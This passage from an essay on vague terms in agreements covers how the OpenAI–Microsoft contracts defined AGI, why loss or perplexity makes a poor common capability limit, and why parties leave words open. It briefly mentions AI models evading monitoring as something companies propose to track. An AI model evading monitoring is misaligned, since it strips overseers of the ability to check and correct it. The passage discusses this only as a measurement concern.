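Parties to a contract can also leave a definition open when a lot of money depends on it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, and AGI became one of the limits on those rights.

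| Terms | How to tell that AGI has arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early public account of the partnership | OpenAI's board decides, using the charter's definition | Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported by the news site The Information in December 2024 | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Microsoft's access to later technology |
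| October 2025 agreement | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | The end of OpenAI's revenue-share payments and of some of Microsoft's research rights |
| April 2026 amendment | No test for the revenue share | Nothing: the payments run until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of technical progress |

The charter's definition doesn't specify how to measure "most economically valuable work". A system might outperform people at tasks that account for 60% of wages but be unable to do all the tasks in most occupations, and readers would disagree about whether it was AGI. Under the early terms, the board of a company that could gain from the answer chose between these readings.

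The profit test measures profit rather than capability, although it looks much more precise. OpenAI could earn $100 billion from a popular product that does only a few things well, or build a far more capable system and earn little from it. The test also depends on what a system is able to earn, so someone would have to forecast its profits.

The panel removed OpenAI's sole control over the answer, but the companies' public announcement gave no criteria for the panel to use. Two panels of equally honest experts could therefore reach different verdicts on the same system. The latest terms avoid this problem for the revenue share by using a cap and a fixed date, 2030, so the companies don't need to agree about intelligence.

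### Perplexity as a limit on AI

OpenAI has since proposed a much more exact measure for a different kind of agreement. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures showing how well its models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text. He suggested that AI companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

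Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which describes Pachocki's limits as based on "loss and other measurements". The summary line of Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) mentions only perplexity, leaving out the other measurements.

Loss and perplexity are two ways of writing the same quantity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. For every token in a test passage, an evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then calculates

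loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

The formula is exact, but the result depends on the test passage and on how the model divides it into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage of 1,000 characters a total probability of 1 in 2^1000. The first divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its average probability per token is 1 in 2^4 and its perplexity is 16. The second divides it into 200 longer tokens, so its average is 1 in 2^5 and its perplexity is 32, even though both models predict the passage equally well. Calculating the loss per character would remove this difference, but companies would have to agree to do so and to use the same passages.

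Companies have not yet agreed on how to measure loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, each company uses its own code, so readers can compare the trends but not the numbers. A common limit of, say, 0.85 would therefore mean something different at each company.

Kaplan's main objection would remain even if all the companies used the same code. Companies first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what the model learns in the second stage. Kaplan compared loss with a capability index called AECI, on which higher scores are better, but the models in that comparison are now old.

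| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

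These few models are enough to show that loss and the index can rank models differently. They don't show that the index is right, since somebody also chose what went into it. But anyone who thinks o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5, for whatever reason, has to accept that loss leaves out something important.

Kaplan raises two other problems. A company could change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains a model or formats the test. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to seek progress through reinforcement learning instead, which could be more dangerous.

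The less accurate of two models can even have the better perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a new model is more confident than an old one, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. For example, suppose model A answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99.9% sure, while model B answers 80% correctly and is always 80% sure. Their perplexities on the correct answers are about 2.0 and 1.65, so model B has the better (lower) score. Model A scores about the same as a model that calls every question fifty-fifty, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes.

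Loss is still useful. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could use it as an early warning and then test the finished model in other ways. That approach is closer to what Pachocki proposed than to what some readers took from the headlines.

The companies could also settle the argument about intelligence by definition. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test." OpenAI and Anthropic could similarly agree that their limit applies only to perplexity. They would then interpret the limit the same way and know when a model had crossed it. But the limit is meant to keep AI within people's ability to understand and monitor it, and the companies would still not know whether a model below the limit was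 safe by that standard.

Anthropic proposes to track several things instead, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the original worry but much harder to define. "Speeds up research" raises the same questions about output, hours and comparison that make productivity claims hard to interpret. The companies may have to combine an exact measure that misses part of the danger with looser ones that track it more directly.

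### The case for leaving a word open

If companies had to define intelligence before they could agree on any limit, they might never agree. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), people can accept a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. For example, they may all support racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. An open word lets them write a constitution or start a negotiation when requiring an exact word would prevent it.

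Sunstein was more interested in people who agree on what to do without agreeing on why. At the rail operator, the HR director and the union might agree that a second screener should read every application the tool rejects. The director wants to avoid lawsuits, and the union wants to protect its members' skills. They can adopt the rule without defining over-reliance. This is a good reason not to define a construct that no decision depends on.

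In a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described another way to cooperate without full agreement. The museum depended on scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who wanted different things from it. They could work together because they shared what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, such as specimens and maps, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. The term "responsible AI" may work like this in a company, by bringing lawyers, engineers and managers to the same meeting.

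The museum's director combined this flexibility with strict rules for how collectors preserved animals and recorded where and when they had caught them. The trappers didn't have to share his interest in evolution, but they had to fill in the labels his way because the specimens would otherwise have been useless to him.

A vague term can help people reach an agreement, but they can't use it to check whether the agreement has been kept. HR, the union and the vendor can all sign a contract that gives the vendor a bonus when "over-reliance is low". When the bonus falls due, someone still has to decide what those words mean, and by then the bonus gives the vendor and the operator reasons to prefer different definitions.

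The operator could get most of the benefit of both approaches by stating in the contract that the parties want to avoid over-reliance and will agree on a definition of it before the first hiring round. Until they agree, the vendor's fee would be fixed and no bonus would depend on the term.
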